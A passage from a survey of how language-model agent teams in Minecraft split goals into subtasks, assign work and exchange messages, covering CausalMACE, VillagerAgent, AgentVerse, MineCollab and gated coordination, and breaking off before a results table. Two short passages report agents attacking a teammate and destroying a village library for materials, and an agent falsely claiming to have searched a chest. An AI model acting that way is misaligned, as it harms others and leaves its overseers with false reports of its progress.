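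2. Put the opposite in place of the original and leave the other rules unchanged.
3. Ask again whether one subtask depends on the other.
4. Repeat this for every rule, and delete the arrow if the answer never changes.

Let $X$ be the pair of subtasks, and let $Y$ be 1 if the model answers that the arrow is needed and 0 if it answers that it is not. $R$ is the original set of $k$ rules, $R_i^*$ is the same set with rule $r_i$ reversed, and $M$ stands for the model's reasoning steps. The effect of one rule is

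$$\mathrm{ATE}(r_i, X) = \mathbb{E}\big(Y \mid X, M, do(R)\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(Y \mid X, M, do(R_i^*)\big)$$

ATE stands for average treatment effect, and $do(\cdot)$ means that the experimenter sets the rules and does not merely observe them. The average over all the rules is

$$\mathrm{ATE}(R, X) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{ATE}(r_i, X)$$

The planner deletes the arrow if this average is zero.

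Suppose a cooking task has four rules, including that an agent cannot cook an item it does not have. When asked about the arrow from catching the rabbit to cooking it, the model first answers yes. It answers no when that rule is reversed, but reversing any of the other three does not change its answer. The average effect is $(1+0+0+0)/4 = 0.25$, so the arrow stays. No rule is relevant to a false arrow from the potato to the rabbit, so if the model wrongly answers yes at first, it still does so whichever rule is reversed. The average effect is then zero, and the arrow is removed. Checking these seven true arrows and one false one would take 32 further answers from the model, plus four to write the reversed rules.

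Chai and colleagues measured what this adds by removing parts of their framework on construction tasks, using six agents and GPT-4o. They tested each removal with both random assignment of agents and their usual method, which steers agents towards less busy parts of the graph.

| Version | Completion, usual assignment | Completion, random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 57.5% | 52.7% |
| Graph without the check | 60.6% | 57.9% |
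| Graph with the check | 76.0% | 72.5% |

An unchecked graph raised completion by only 3 points under the usual assignment, and the check added another 15. The check added about as much with random assignment, so its gain is less likely to depend on how the framework assigns work. The graph alone did more for speed, raising the efficiency score, which relates completion to working time, from 5.3 to 7.7. Adding the check raised it to 8.2.

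These gains are large, but they don't establish that the check works for the reason given. The ablation evaluates finished buildings, not individual arrows, so it cannot show how many of the deleted arrows were false. A useful comparison would be a version that asks the same question several times without reversing any rule and takes the majority answer. If that did nearly as well, most of the benefit would come from asking more often.

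The check can also delete a correct arrow when two rules support it. In the construction prompt, one rule requires an agent to take a block from a container before placing it, and another requires the agent to equip the block first, which it can do only if it has the block. Both rules imply that the agent must fetch a block before placing it, so reversing only one leaves that order in place. A model that reasons well could therefore answer yes every time, and the check would delete the arrow. The ablation suggests that such losses are smaller than the gains, at least for buildings.

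The check does not add missing arrows, so if the model never connected the bowl with the stew, an agent may try to make the stew without a bowl. Chai and colleagues also warn that the method depends heavily on the model's reasoning ability and is poorly suited to smaller models.

### A recipe library: prerequisites in code

Minecraft's recipes are fixed, so a program can look up what each item requires. *Parallelized Planning-Acting for Multi-Agent LLM Systems in Minecraft* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a library, built on Mineflayer, that does this for more than 790 kinds of item. The model names an item, and ordinary code works out everything that has to be done first.

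The main function, "obtainItem", looks up whether an item comes from crafting, mining, smelting or some other source such as hunting, and calls the matching function. That function checks the agent's inventory and calls "obtainItem" again for whatever is missing. For an agent with an empty inventory, a single request for rabbit stew unfolds like this:

1. The stew comes from crafting. The recipe lists five ingredients, and the agent has none of them.
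2. A baked potato comes from a furnace and needs a raw potato. The agent gets one, prepares the furnace and fuel, and bakes it.
3. A cooked rabbit also comes from a furnace and needs a raw rabbit, so the agent goes hunting.
4. A bowl needs planks, and planks need a log. The agent cuts a tree and crafts its way back up to the bowl.
5. The carrot and the mushroom need no other ingredients, so the agent collects them.
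6. All five ingredients are now in the inventory, and the agent crafts the stew.

If any of this requires a tool that the agent lacks, the code fetches or makes the tool in the same way.

Li and colleagues write the procedure as a recursion. A task $v_i$ asks for $c_i$ units of an item $t_i$, and $I(t_i)$ is the number the agent already has. The list of things to do, $\Psi$, is empty if $I(t_i) \ge c_i$. Otherwise it is

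$$\Psi(v_i) = \{v_i\} \cup \bigcup_{(v_j,v_i)\in E} \Psi\left(v_j^{(\phi(v_j,v_i)\,\cdot\, c_i)}\right), \qquad \phi(v_j,v_i) = \frac{r_{ij}}{n_{out}}$$

Here $E$ is the set of arrows, $r_{ij}$ is the amount of ingredient $t_j$ that one use of the recipe takes, and $n_{out}$ is the number of items it makes. The superscript gives the amount of the ingredient to obtain. Three planks make four bowls, so $\phi = 3/4$, and the formula gives three quarters of a plank for a single bowl. The game does not allow this, and the published code requires the full three planks.

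To test the library, Li and colleagues had a single agent try to obtain five items, with and without the recursive step. The agent used Qwen-Plus, and the game kept running while the model generated its responses.

| Item | With recursion | Without recursion |
|---|---|---|
| Crafting table | 100%, 0.3 min | 100%, 2.8 min |
| Wooden tool | 100%, 0.6 min | 80%, 4.6 min |
| Stone tool | 100%, 1.4 min | 0% |
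| Iron tool | 100%, 4.7 min | 0% |
| Diamond | 100%, 6.2 min | 0% |

Without the recursion, the model had to plan the prerequisites itself, and it failed at everything from stone tools onwards. Not all language models are this limited. In Chai and colleagues' single-agent tests, an agent using GPT-4o obtained cobblestone every time and diamonds in 41% of attempts, so the failures were probably due in large part to Qwen-Plus and to how Li and colleagues set up the comparison. Recipe lookup still seems worth using, because the GPT-4o agent failed to get diamonds in most attempts and a lookup takes almost no compute.

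Li and colleagues also argue that the library saves model calls, because a model that plans one step at a time needs a call for each step. The stew would take about ten calls that way, one for each item from the log to the finished dish, but only one with the library. The argument is weaker against VillagerAgent and CausalMACE, which get several subtasks from one answer. A better reason to use code is that it does not leave out required items, such as the bowl for the stew.

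However, the library does not divide work between agents. Each request runs inside one agent and counts only that agent's inventory. If Bob already has a carrot and Alice requests the stew, Alice's code will still send her to find another carrot. The request also handles the ingredients one at a time, even though the potato and the rabbit don't depend on each other. To split the work, the models have to agree that Alice will request a baked potato and Bob a cooked rabbit, and then arrange to bring the two together.

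### When the rules are unfamiliar

For crafting with standard recipes, code is a better choice than a model because it can look the recipes up in a table. Many other goals have no such table. An escape room's rules are posted on signs, and a blueprint lists blocks but not who should fetch them. A model can at least propose a plan for such a task, and if someone can write down the rules, a check like the one in CausalMACE can remove some of the plan's mistakes. Code can often still do part of the work, such as using a blueprint's coordinates to determine that one block lies below another.

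Breaking a goal into subtasks is hardest when nobody has written down the game's rules and the model remembers them wrongly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, asked a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which items each Minecraft item requires. Its answers left out real requirements and included items that do not exist. When they told the model that a plan had failed and asked it to correct itself, it often repeated the same errors. This is a problem for any method that repairs a plan by asking the same model again, although larger models may do better.

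The XENON system lets a single agent correct the graph by playing. Whenever the agent obtains a new item, the program replaces all the arrows into that item with arrows from the items the game actually consumed. For example, a model might list salt as a requirement for rabbit stew and omit the bowl. Once the agent has made one stew, the program removes salt from the stew's requirements and adds the bowl.

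The first success is harder to reach because the agent learns only whether an attempt succeeded or failed. A failure could mean that an ingredient is missing or that the agent chose the wrong action, such as smelting something it should craft. XENON counts successes and failures separately for mining, crafting and smelting. It treats the arrows as wrong only after all three actions have failed repeatedly. It then replaces the item's requirements with those of similarly named items that the agent has already made. For rabbit stew, that might be mushroom stew, which does need a bowl. If the agent still cannot obtain an item after many revisions, XENON treats the item as possibly invented and removes it from the requirements of everything else.

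Lee and colleagues report that XENON with this small model outperformed earlier agents that used much larger ones, including GPT-4, and that it kept working when they changed the game's rules. An agent with a fixed recipe library would keep following the old recipes. XENON's approach involves many failed attempts, so it suits a team only if failure does little harm and the team will need the same recipes again. For example, it makes little sense to learn the order of switches this way in an escape room that the team will enter once.

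### When the world changes during the work

Even a correct plan can go out of date, since a teammate may use the last carrot or a wolf may kill the rabbit. Yi and colleagues designed the tasks in TickingCollabBench, where blocks vanish and lava spreads, so that a plan made once at the start would fail. CausalMACE is vulnerable to such changes because it draws its graph before the agents begin. The agents can reconsider how to carry out a subtask, but the graph stays the same. The recipe library works somewhat better because every new request starts from the current inventory. If the agent has lost its baked potato, the next request for stew will include baking another, but the library would not account for lava covering the only potato field.

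AgentVerse and VillagerAgent plan again between rounds, but recent work has moved towards changing the plan while agents are carrying it out. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026), a lead agent maintains a graph of subtasks that can change from one round to the next. Workers start on its "frontier", the waiting subtasks whose predecessors are all done. This is the same test VillagerAgent uses, applied to a changing graph. The graph also distinguishes finished work from verified work, which would help when an agent wrongly reports having cooked the rabbit.

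*GraphThink* (2026), a planner for household-style tasks in simulated environments, uses a model to decide whether to keep or revise the plan when an action fails or a subtask ends. The model works from an updated record of the scene, and a graph of permitted transitions between subtasks limits what it can propose. In the stew example, it would reconsider the plan as soon as the rabbit escaped, but not during an uneventful walk to the carrot.

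Some evidence suggests that replanning matters outside games. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) tested teams of agents that operate ordinary computer programs on four benchmarks. On three of them, most tasks needed at least one change of plan. Removing parts of the system showed that its advantage over a single agent came mainly from continuous replanning and parallel work. A Minecraft world with spreading lava usually changes more on its own than a computer program does, so replanning probably matters at least as much in Minecraft. Replanning also takes time, which is a serious problem if the game keeps running while the agents plan.

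Code can make some of these changes safer without another model call. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent that finds its subtask too large can propose splitting it. For example, an agent trying to make a bowl might find no wood nearby and ask for a separate subtask of finding a forest. A rule-based controller accepts the proposal only if it refers to something that happened during the agent's work, describes its subtasks and arrows properly, stays within resource limits and creates no loop. Otherwise the graph stays as it is, and the agent gets feedback and chooses another action. These checks test the proposal's form more than whether it makes sense, so a needless arrow from the potato to the rabbit could pass them all, because it is properly written and makes no loop.

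## Deciding which agent does what

A subtask graph shows that a team can fetch a potato and catch a rabbit at the same time, but not which agent should do which. Suppose Alice is 10 blocks from the potato and 12 from the rabbit, while Bob is 15 blocks from the potato and 40 from the rabbit. If Alice fetches the potato because it is nearer, Bob has to walk 40 blocks to the rabbit. If she catches the rabbit instead, neither walks more than 15.

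A program can quickly find the best assignment when each agent gets a single job. The problem becomes much harder when agents do several jobs in a row, because where one job ends affects how long the next takes. Yi and colleagues compare it to planning routes for several travelling salesmen, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Frameworks therefore assign jobs using a model's judgement or a simple rule.

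### AgentVerse: a recruiter that writes descriptions

AgentVerse begins by deciding who should be on the team. One model call, the recruiter $M_r$, receives the goal $g$ and writes a list of expert descriptions:

$$\mathcal{M} = M_r(g)$$

Each description goes into the prompt of one agent. For a calculator programming task, the group included a user interface designer and a software tester. If the result falls short of the goal, the evaluation stage sends written feedback to the recruiter, which uses it to revise the group for the next round. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a group advising on a hydrogen storage station in Ohio had different experts by the second round, and the new experts raised points the first group had missed.

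Chen and colleagues set the number of experts by hand, at four for writing code and two for maths problems, rather than letting the recruiter choose it. They kept the maths groups small because extra reviewers made it more likely that one would wrongly criticise a correct solution.

It is unclear how much recruitment helps. On a standard set of programming problems, GPT-4 solved 83.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 87.2% as a single agent inside AgentVerse and 89.0% as a group. The single agent used recruitment, evaluation and automatic tests of its code, and none of the three settings removed only the recruiter.

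There is no evidence about recruitment in Minecraft, because Chen and colleagues skipped that step, reasoning that a game usually has a fixed set of players. This was probably sensible. If the stew lacks a mushroom, a recruiter could change Charlie's description from "chef" to "forager", but the new description wouldn't bring Charlie any closer to a mushroom.

### VillagerAgent: matching by position, items and history

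VillagerAgent has a separate agent controller, a model call that pairs the subtasks that are ready, $\mathbb{N}_{ready}$, with agents:

$$\mathrm{AC}(E, \mathbb{N}_{ready}, \mathbb{A}, \mathbb{S}) \rightarrow [(A_i, N_i), \dots]$$

Here $E$ describes the surroundings, $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of agents and $\mathbb{S}$ their current states. The prompt lists what the model should consider: each agent's location, possessions and health, its abilities, and how it performed on earlier subtasks. It also sets some rules:

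- Each subtask gets exactly the number of agents it calls for.
- Those agents must come from the candidates that the task decomposer named for the subtask.
- No agent works on two subtasks at once.
- As few agents as possible stay unassigned.

Suppose the team can now bake the potato and catch the rabbit. Alice is standing by the furnace with a raw potato, Bob is in a meadow with a sword, and Charlie is far away and badly hurt. The controller should give the baking to Alice and the rabbit to Bob, with a written reason for each choice. If each subtask calls for one agent, Charlie gets nothing, and a better controller could not change that because the graph has only two subtasks ready.

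The framework then starts all the assigned agents together. Each agent's prompt includes the states of the agents that handled the preceding subtasks, so if Alice later has to cook the rabbit, she can learn that Bob is carrying it.

The candidate rule is a weak point, because the decomposer picks the candidates before the controller compares the agents. If the decomposer names only Charlie for the rabbit, the controller cannot send Bob, even though Bob is standing next to it. Dong and colleagues tested their framework as a whole, so their scores don't show how much the controller contributes.

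Some evidence suggests that newer models still assign work imperfectly. On the vanishing-blocks task, with the game paused while the model ran, a central planner using GPT-5.1 succeeded in 62% of attempts. Yi and colleagues' program, which assigns targets by hand-made rules, succeeded in 80%. But the program received a report whenever a block appeared or vanished, so part of the difference comes from better information.

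### CausalMACE: sending agents to the least busy path

CausalMACE uses a formula to assign work. Each path in its graph is a chain of subtasks, such as "catch the rabbit, cook the rabbit, combine the ingredients". The framework finds the paths with a depth-first search, which follows one chain to its end, then returns to the last fork and takes the next branch. Each agent takes a whole path and gets another when it has finished.

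To choose a path for a free agent, the framework calculates how busy each path $p$ is:

$$br_p = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{d_i}, \qquad p^* = \arg\min_p\, br_p$$

The sum covers the agents already working on the path, and $d_i$ is the number of subtasks between the path's entrance and agent $i$'s current subtask. The free agent goes to $p^*$, the path with the lowest busy rate.

Suppose a team is building a house with one path for the east wall and one for the west wall. Alice and Bob are on the east path, two and four subtasks from its entrance. Charlie is on the west path, one subtask from its entrance. The busy rates are

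$$br_{east} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75, \qquad br_{west} = \tfrac{1}{1} = 1$$

The next free agent goes to the east wall, even though Alice and Bob are already there, because they have moved on from the first subtasks. At the west wall, it would start right behind Charlie. Once Charlie moves one subtask further, the west path's rate drops to 0.5 and the west path becomes the better choice.

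Chai and colleagues also replaced this rule with random assignment in the construction tests described earlier. In the full framework, completion fell from 76.0% to 72.5% and efficiency from 8.20 to 6.98. Efficiency also fell in the two reduced versions.

| Version | Efficiency with busy rate | Efficiency with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 5.31 | 3.93 |
| Graph without the causal check | 7.73 | 5.12 |
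| Graph with the causal check | 8.20 | 6.98 |

Efficiency is completion divided by working time, so it rises when agents build more as well as when they finish sooner. For the full framework, dividing average completion by average efficiency gives about 9.3 minutes of work with the busy rate and 10.4 without it. This saving of roughly a tenth is useful but smaller than the gain in efficiency. Chai and colleagues think random assignment takes longer because agents repeat each other's actions and share the work unevenly.

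The busy rate improved both scores in all three versions, so the improvement is less likely to be due to chance. But random assignment is easy to beat. A stronger test would compare the busy rate with sending each agent to the path with the fewest agents, or to the nearest path. It is also unclear what the busy rate measured in the version without a graph, which has no paths.

The formula also divides by zero when an agent is on the first subtask of its path, where $d_i = 0$. Treating the result as infinite would keep newcomers off that path until the agent moves on, while numbering subtasks from 1 could let them join it sooner. Suppose one agent is just starting the east path and three agents are one subtask into the west path. The first reading sends a newcomer west. The second gives rates of 1 for the east path and 1.5 for the west, so it sends the newcomer east.

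The rule also does not account for where agents are, what they carry or how long each subtask takes. Chai and colleagues found that workloads sometimes became less even because some paths contained harder subtasks. These omissions may not matter much when agents are building a wall with materials from a shared chest. But if only one agent can mine, the least busy path could easily go to an agent that cannot do the work.

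### Roles in the prompt and roles in the game

A role such as "miner" may exist only in an agent's prompt, while the agent has the same commands and tools as everyone else. Or it may reflect a real difference, such as owning the only pickaxe. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, makes a similar distinction between agents that vary mainly in their prompts and agents with different models or functions. A simple test is to swap two agents' descriptions and change nothing else. If both can do their new jobs, their roles existed only in their prompts.

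A role description can still change what agents do. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from teams solving maths problems. With roles, every agent gave its own final answer in at most 12% of first rounds. Without them, this happened in at least 85%, mostly because the agent that had been the planner began answering too. Part of the increase probably came from the new prompt, which also included a request for every agent's best answer so far. The roles did not improve the team's first answer.

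Whether a role description divides the work also depends on the surroundings. If there is one rock and one furnace, the labels "miner" and "cook" are enough for each agent to know where to go. If there are six rocks and no furnace, both agents may well walk to the same rock, because copies of one model tend to reason alike. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the symmetry trap. In its remedy, each agent works out the same division of the targets and then takes the part that matches its role. For example, both agents could number the rocks from west to east, with the miner taking the first three and the cook the rest. The agents don't need to exchange messages, but the method works less well when they use different models, because they may divide the targets differently.

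Roles based on tools avoid this problem. In a Minecraft gathering task from *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, the agents have complementary tools for collecting wood, stone and iron, so which agent collects each resource depends on who has the tool for it.

In ALEM, which lies between these cases, a non-specialist whose chance of success is $1-\alpha$ needs $1/(1-\alpha)$ attempts on average, or about 1.4 on Easy and 10 on Hard. If a failed attempt takes only one step, waiting for the specialist is hardly ever worthwhile on Easy, but on Hard it is worth waiting up to about nine steps. The best assignment therefore depends on the size of the difference in ability, which a label such as "miner" does not specify.

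Tessera and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of role assignment with language models in a game world. They teamed Gemini 3.1 Pro with two Gemma models. The team earned 5.0% of the coordination reward on Hard with Gemini as the warrior, and 8.6% when they rotated all three roles so that Gemini was the miner. The same models averaged 11.9% when each played with copies of itself. Role assignment seems to matter, but the result comes from one team with about ten runs per arrangement. Because all three roles changed at once, the test also cannot show which change helped.

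### Three agents with the same or different abilities

Dong and colleagues' rabbit stew test, described earlier, used two kinds of team: one in which every agent could cook, mine and attack, and one in which each agent could do only one of these. Every agent also had seven basic commands, for a total of ten per agent in the first team and eight in the second. Each team as a whole had all ten commands.

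| Average of six runs | Same abilities | Different abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | 56.7% | 36.7% |
| Efficiency (% per minute) | 3.91 | 2.87 |
| Evenness of contributed items | 60.2% | 30.5% |

Dong and colleagues blame the drop on bottlenecks. In the team with different abilities, only one agent can attack the rabbit and only one can cook it. If the hunter gets lost, the cook cannot take over. The finished meat also has to be passed from one agent to another. In the other team, any agent can catch the rabbit, carry it to the furnace and cook it without a handover.

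The team with different abilities could score lower because it has more to coordinate, but also because its agents can't fill in for one another. Suppose each agent that can hunt succeeds 70% of the time. A team with one hunter then gets a rabbit 70% of the time, but if all three agents can hunt and each tries independently when the others fail, the chance rises to $1 - 0.3^3 = 97\%$. Splitting the abilities would therefore lower the score even if the team coordinated perfectly. Running both teams with a scripted controller that always makes the right assignments would show how much of the drop is due to coordination.

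*Beyond Individual Intelligence* concludes that giving agents different capabilities consistently improves multi-agent systems. That is compatible with this result, because adding a specialist gives a team a new ability, whereas Dong and colleagues only removed abilities from agents. Their result suggests that agents should keep every command they can use, unless the purpose is to test how they cope without some. The reasoning about backups holds even if the measured drop is imprecise.

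### Division of labour that nobody assigned

Agents sometimes rearrange the work themselves. Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of such behaviour in Minecraft.

They call the first volunteering. In the paper-making episodes described earlier, Bob objected to waiting while Alice gathered all the sugar cane, and Alice later offered Bob her cane. In another episode, Alice and Bob had finished their jobs but Charlie still needed leather, so they offered to help him.

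In one example of conformity, Charlie started crafting unrelated items when all three agents were supposed to be gathering leather. Alice and Bob criticised this in the next discussion, and Charlie went back to gathering leather. Conforming helped here because the critics were right. The GPT-3.5 agents conformed in much the same way when they gave up correct maths answers after mistaken criticism.

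The destructive cases are more worrying. Agents sometimes attacked a teammate or destroyed a village library to get materials instead of gathering them. AgentVerse passes the agents' inventories to the next discussion, where a book taken from a destroyed library looks the same as a crafted one, so the agents may treat the theft as good progress. To prevent this, a framework would have to record how agents obtain items, or forbid certain actions.

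These are selected episodes, and Chen and colleagues do not say how often such behaviour occurred. The volunteering may also be less spontaneous than it looks, because the AgentVerse prompt that Dong and colleagues used tells agents to divide the work so that they can do it in parallel, and to object to poor divisions. If the original prompt was similar, Bob was following instructions when he refused to stand idle.

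Later studies have started to count how often agents divide up work. Tessera and colleagues used a language model to classify messages from ALEM. It labelled 41.1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's messages as assigning an action to a teammate, compared with 31.1% of Gemma 4 31B's. Gemini's teams also coordinated better, but the messages may not be the reason, because the models differ in many other ways. *TerraLingua* (2026), which studies populations of language-model agents, has labels for specialisation, role switching and division of labour within groups. Applying such labels to every episode would show how often each behaviour occurs, which the AgentVerse examples do not.

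*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) gives the clearest count of how agents divided the work. It used small language models trained on the games themselves, including Cleanup, in which apples grow only if some players keep a river clean. Without role labels, seven agents split into three that ate 57 to 60 apples each, three that cleaned and ate none, and one that hardly moved.

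The same study tested whether good scores in Overcooked came from teamwork. In a kitchen called Asymmetric Advantages, each agent could still deliver soup alone, so each had learned the whole job. In Forced Coordination, the trained pair averaged 7.6 deliveries, but neither agent could deliver any alone.

That difference between kitchens fits an earlier result with agents trained by trial and error. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (2025) found that agents' specialisation depends on bottlenecks that stop them from each doing the whole job at the same time. The number of pots had the largest effect, plausibly because agents that each make their own soup have to queue when there is only one pot. Where there is plenty of space and equipment, a designer may not need to assign roles.

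### Signs of bad assignment

Three problems are fairly easy to find in a game's log.

| Sign | What the log shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Idle agent | An agent has nothing to do although a subtask it could do is ready | The controller overlooked it, or it is waiting for others to finish |
| Duplicated work | Two agents go for the same block, or the team collects more than it needs | Similar agents chose alike, or nobody divided the quantity |
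| Stuck item | One agent holds something that another needs for its next step | The plan has no handover, or gives the step to the wrong agent |

When agents are idle because no subtask is ready, the problem is in the graph. In the team that Yi and colleagues ran with a central planner, agents also waited because their assigned actions took different amounts of time, and the idle share grew with team size. Waiting can also be the right choice. In Commons Harvest, another game from *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, about two agents harvested while the others held back, which kept the shared apple patches alive.

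Conversely, agents may all be busy yet achieve little. In the stew experiment, completion was 20 points lower for the team whose agents had different abilities than for the team whose agents had the same ones. The balance score, which compares agents' working times, was only slightly lower, at 92.2% compared with 95.5%.

Duplicated work needs a similar check. VillagerAgent's prompt allows identical subtasks when they speed things up, and two agents can both collect wheat if the team needs a lot of it. But if the recipe takes three wheat, "collect three wheat" should be assigned only once. Writing the quantity into each assignment prevents the duplication.

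When an agent has trouble handing over an item, it can be easier to give that agent the job that needs it. Any player can use a crafting table once it is on the ground, so in the paper-making episode Bob could have placed his next to Alice and let her make the paper without handing over the cane. Similarly, if Alice holds three of the five stew ingredients and Bob and Charlie hold one each, the stew takes two handovers if Alice makes it and four if Bob does.

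A program can catch some bad assignments before any agent moves. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) groups agents by the task each one intends to do. A program then estimates whether each group will meet the task's requirements for timing, position, the number and abilities of its agents, and anything that must be done first. If an estimate falls below a set threshold, the program opens a channel in which the group can revise its plans and call in other agents. For example, if two agents set out for a rock that takes three to break, they can recruit a third before walking there. This method improved task success in two environments but required more messages and decisions. The program checks only for unmet requirements, so it would not flag five agents heading for a rock that needs three.

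## Deciding when agents should exchange messages

Even when a job is divided well, agents can lack information they need. If Alice burns the last coal while Bob is walking to the furnace with a raw rabbit, Bob's assignment is still correct, but he can no longer carry it out. He needs to know about the coal, and designers have four main ways to arrange this.

Designers can forbid messages and route everything through a planner, as VillagerAgent does. They can give the team a shared memory that every agent reads and updates, or let agents talk whenever they like. Another option is to let an agent send a message only when a set condition is met, much as COOP² opens a channel only for a group whose plan looks likely to fail.

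### No messages, with a planner in the middle

VillagerAgent's planning prompt states that the agents cannot communicate with one another. A component called the state manager supplies some of what messages would carry. It uses a model call to rewrite the summary $S_i$ of each agent's situation from the agent's recent actions $H_i$:

$$S_i \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(prompt_a, S_i, H_i)$$

These summaries are the agent states that VillagerAgent's planner, controller and base agents work from.

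Agents don't have to read or answer chat, but information can reach them late. An agent may spend up to 120 seconds on one subtask, so Bob may not learn about the coal until the planner plans again. The delay matters little if the subtasks really are independent, as the prompt requires.

Dong and colleagues use the chest example described earlier to argue for central control. In AgentVerse's first round of discussion, Alice falsely claimed to have searched a chest, and Bob's next steps then depended on a bucket that nobody had collected.

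The example is a single episode, chosen by researchers whose competing framework does not use discussion, and it involves their modified version of AgentVerse. It shows that the error can happen but not how often.

Banning messages doesn't rule out the error either. A model also writes VillagerAgent's state summaries, and it could describe a search that never took place. The summaries are probably safer mainly because they are based on a list of actions, whereas Alice's report in the discussion wasn't based on any such record.

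### Free conversation in MineCollab

In MINDcraft, an agent can open a conversation with any teammate and end it at will. When a message arrives, the agent can reply, ignore it, do something else or talk to another teammate. Only two agents can be in a conversation at once. The software slows the conversation while one of them is acting and pauses it while both are, which gives the actions time to finish.

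White and colleagues used this platform for their MineCollab benchmark, which has three kinds of task:

- In cooking, the team makes one or more dishes in a world that contains all the ingredients and equipment.
- In crafting, the agents start with different items and have to combine them, for example into a bookshelf. Some agents cannot look up the recipe.
- In construction, the agents build from a blueprint, but no agent has all the materials and tools. One might handle the stone base and another the wooden roof.

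Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It succeeded in 64% of cooking tasks and 47% of crafting tasks, and scored 36% in construction, which measures how closely the building matches the blueprint. GPT-4o's results were 40%, 17% and 31%. Both models were released in 2024, so these results are out of date.

The more lasting result comes from tasks in which agents must explain a plan. In a cooking variant called Hell's Kitchen, an agent may have to bake a cake while a teammate holds the recipe. In the crafting tasks, White and colleagues hid the steps from some of the agents. Every model did worse on these tasks. The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 15%, but its body reports a drop of over 15%. *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, the version listed for the NeurIPS 2025 conference, also reports up to 15%.

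In two crafting failures with Llama 3.3 70B, the agents were talking but left out a number or a request. In the first, Jill knew that a compass takes four iron ingots, but Andy could not work this out from her messages and tried to make one with two. In the second, Andy knew the plan for a campfire and Jill had the coal it needed. He remarked that she had coal but never asked her for it. Jill, who could not see the plan, concluded that they had to smelt charcoal and went looking for things they did not need.

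Language may explain only part of the 15% drop. An agent without a recipe has to notice that it lacks one, ask the right teammate, understand the answer and follow it. A useful comparison would be to have a program send the same agent the recipe as a ready-made message. If the drop disappeared, the problem would lie in asking and explaining.

Success also fell steeply as teams grew. In cooking and crafting, it dropped from as high as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, although each agent had no more to do. White and colleagues blame the growing load of coordination, and their examples support this. In one, three agents had to make bread, a baked potato and a cake. Andy asked Jill for sugar cane, but Bob had collected it. Jill replied that Andy had it himself. Andy then searched for more cane and found none, and the team failed.

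A single message to the whole team could have prevented this, but MINDcraft conversations have only two participants. As a team grows from two agents to five, the number of pairs rises from one to ten, and an agent with news for everyone needs four conversations instead of one. Some of the drop may therefore come from the messaging design and not from the models.

### Gated coordination: a test before each request

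In *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game*, Jian, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the view that agents ask for help too readily. An agent that runs out of planks can often make more instead of interrupting a teammate to ask for them. Their system therefore keeps messaging off until a program determines that a request is worthwhile.

Each agent has a private state that records its inventory, current subtask, position, any obstacle and recent actions. The system updates this state only with outcomes that the game confirms, so it should not record a search that never happened. The public state is a board of short records, each with a sender, a receiver, an item and a quantity. Agents can use the board only for moves such as requesting a material, offering a transfer or replying that they cannot supply something, and not for chat.

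When an agent is working, the system goes through these steps:

1. It updates the private state and checks for a known type of obstacle, such as a missing material. If there is none, the agent carries on.
2. Fixed rules settle the obvious cases.
3. For the rest, a program calculates a score for asking the team.
4. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, the agent deals with the problem alone. If it is at or above an upper threshold, the agent sends a request.
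5. If the score lies between the thresholds, a language model gets a short card of facts and decides between the two.
6. An agent working alone tries crafting, then smelting, then collecting what it needs. It can also skip the step if other work is available.
7. If a request fails or nobody answers in time, the agent goes back to working alone and cannot ask about that kind of problem again for a while.

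The score combines five ratings, each a whole number from 0 to 3:

$$S = 4C + 2R + 2I - 2L - H$$

Criticality, $C$, measures how much later work depends on the blocked step. Coordination advantage, $R$, is high when a nearby teammate has the item to spare. Downstream impact, $I$, measures how far the delay spreads through the team. Local recoverability, $L$, is high when the agent can easily solve the problem alone, and $H$ rises when earlier requests about the same problem have failed. Jian and colleagues chose the formula's weights by searching for those that worked best on a separate set of tasks.

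#### One case with numbers

Suppose Alice is building a wall and runs out of oak planks. The missing block supports only a window, so $C=1$. Bob is within reach and has planks to spare, so $R=2$. Fetching her own would take her slightly out of her way, so $I=1$. But she has logs and a crafting table close by, so $L=2$, and she has not asked before, so $H=0$. The score is

$$S = 4(1) + 2(2) + 2(1) - 2(2) - 0 = 6$$

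Scores can range from −9 to 24, so the system rescales a score of 6 to $(6+9)/33 \approx 0.45$. This falls between the thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5, so the model decides.

Small changes in the situation can settle the matter without the model:

| Situation | $C$ | $R$ | $I$ | $L$ | $H$ | $S$ | Rescaled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.45 | Model decides |
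| Bob has no planks | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | Alice makes her own |
| The whole team is waiting for this block | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.82 | Alice asks Bob |

The gap between the thresholds is narrow. Only scores of 5, 6 and 7 fall inside it.

One of Jian and colleagues' examples doesn't fit these numbers. An agent lacks a redstone repeater, a circuit part, with $C=3$, $I=3$ and $L=0$, and they say the score falls between the thresholds. With the published weights, the score is at least 15, or 0.73 after rescaling, even if no teammate can help and earlier requests have failed. That is high enough for the program to send the request without consulting a model. The example may use other weights, but with the published ones a refusal barely lowers the score for a critical item, so the waiting period after a failed request has to stop the agent from asking repeatedly.

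#### Results on construction tasks

Jian and colleagues added the gate to MINDcraft, where agents talk freely, and to VillagerAgent, which has a central planner. They used both platforms' standard construction tasks and harder tasks of their own, in which different agents hold different materials. The scores below measure how much of the blueprint the team built correctly, and the action counts are totals for the whole team.

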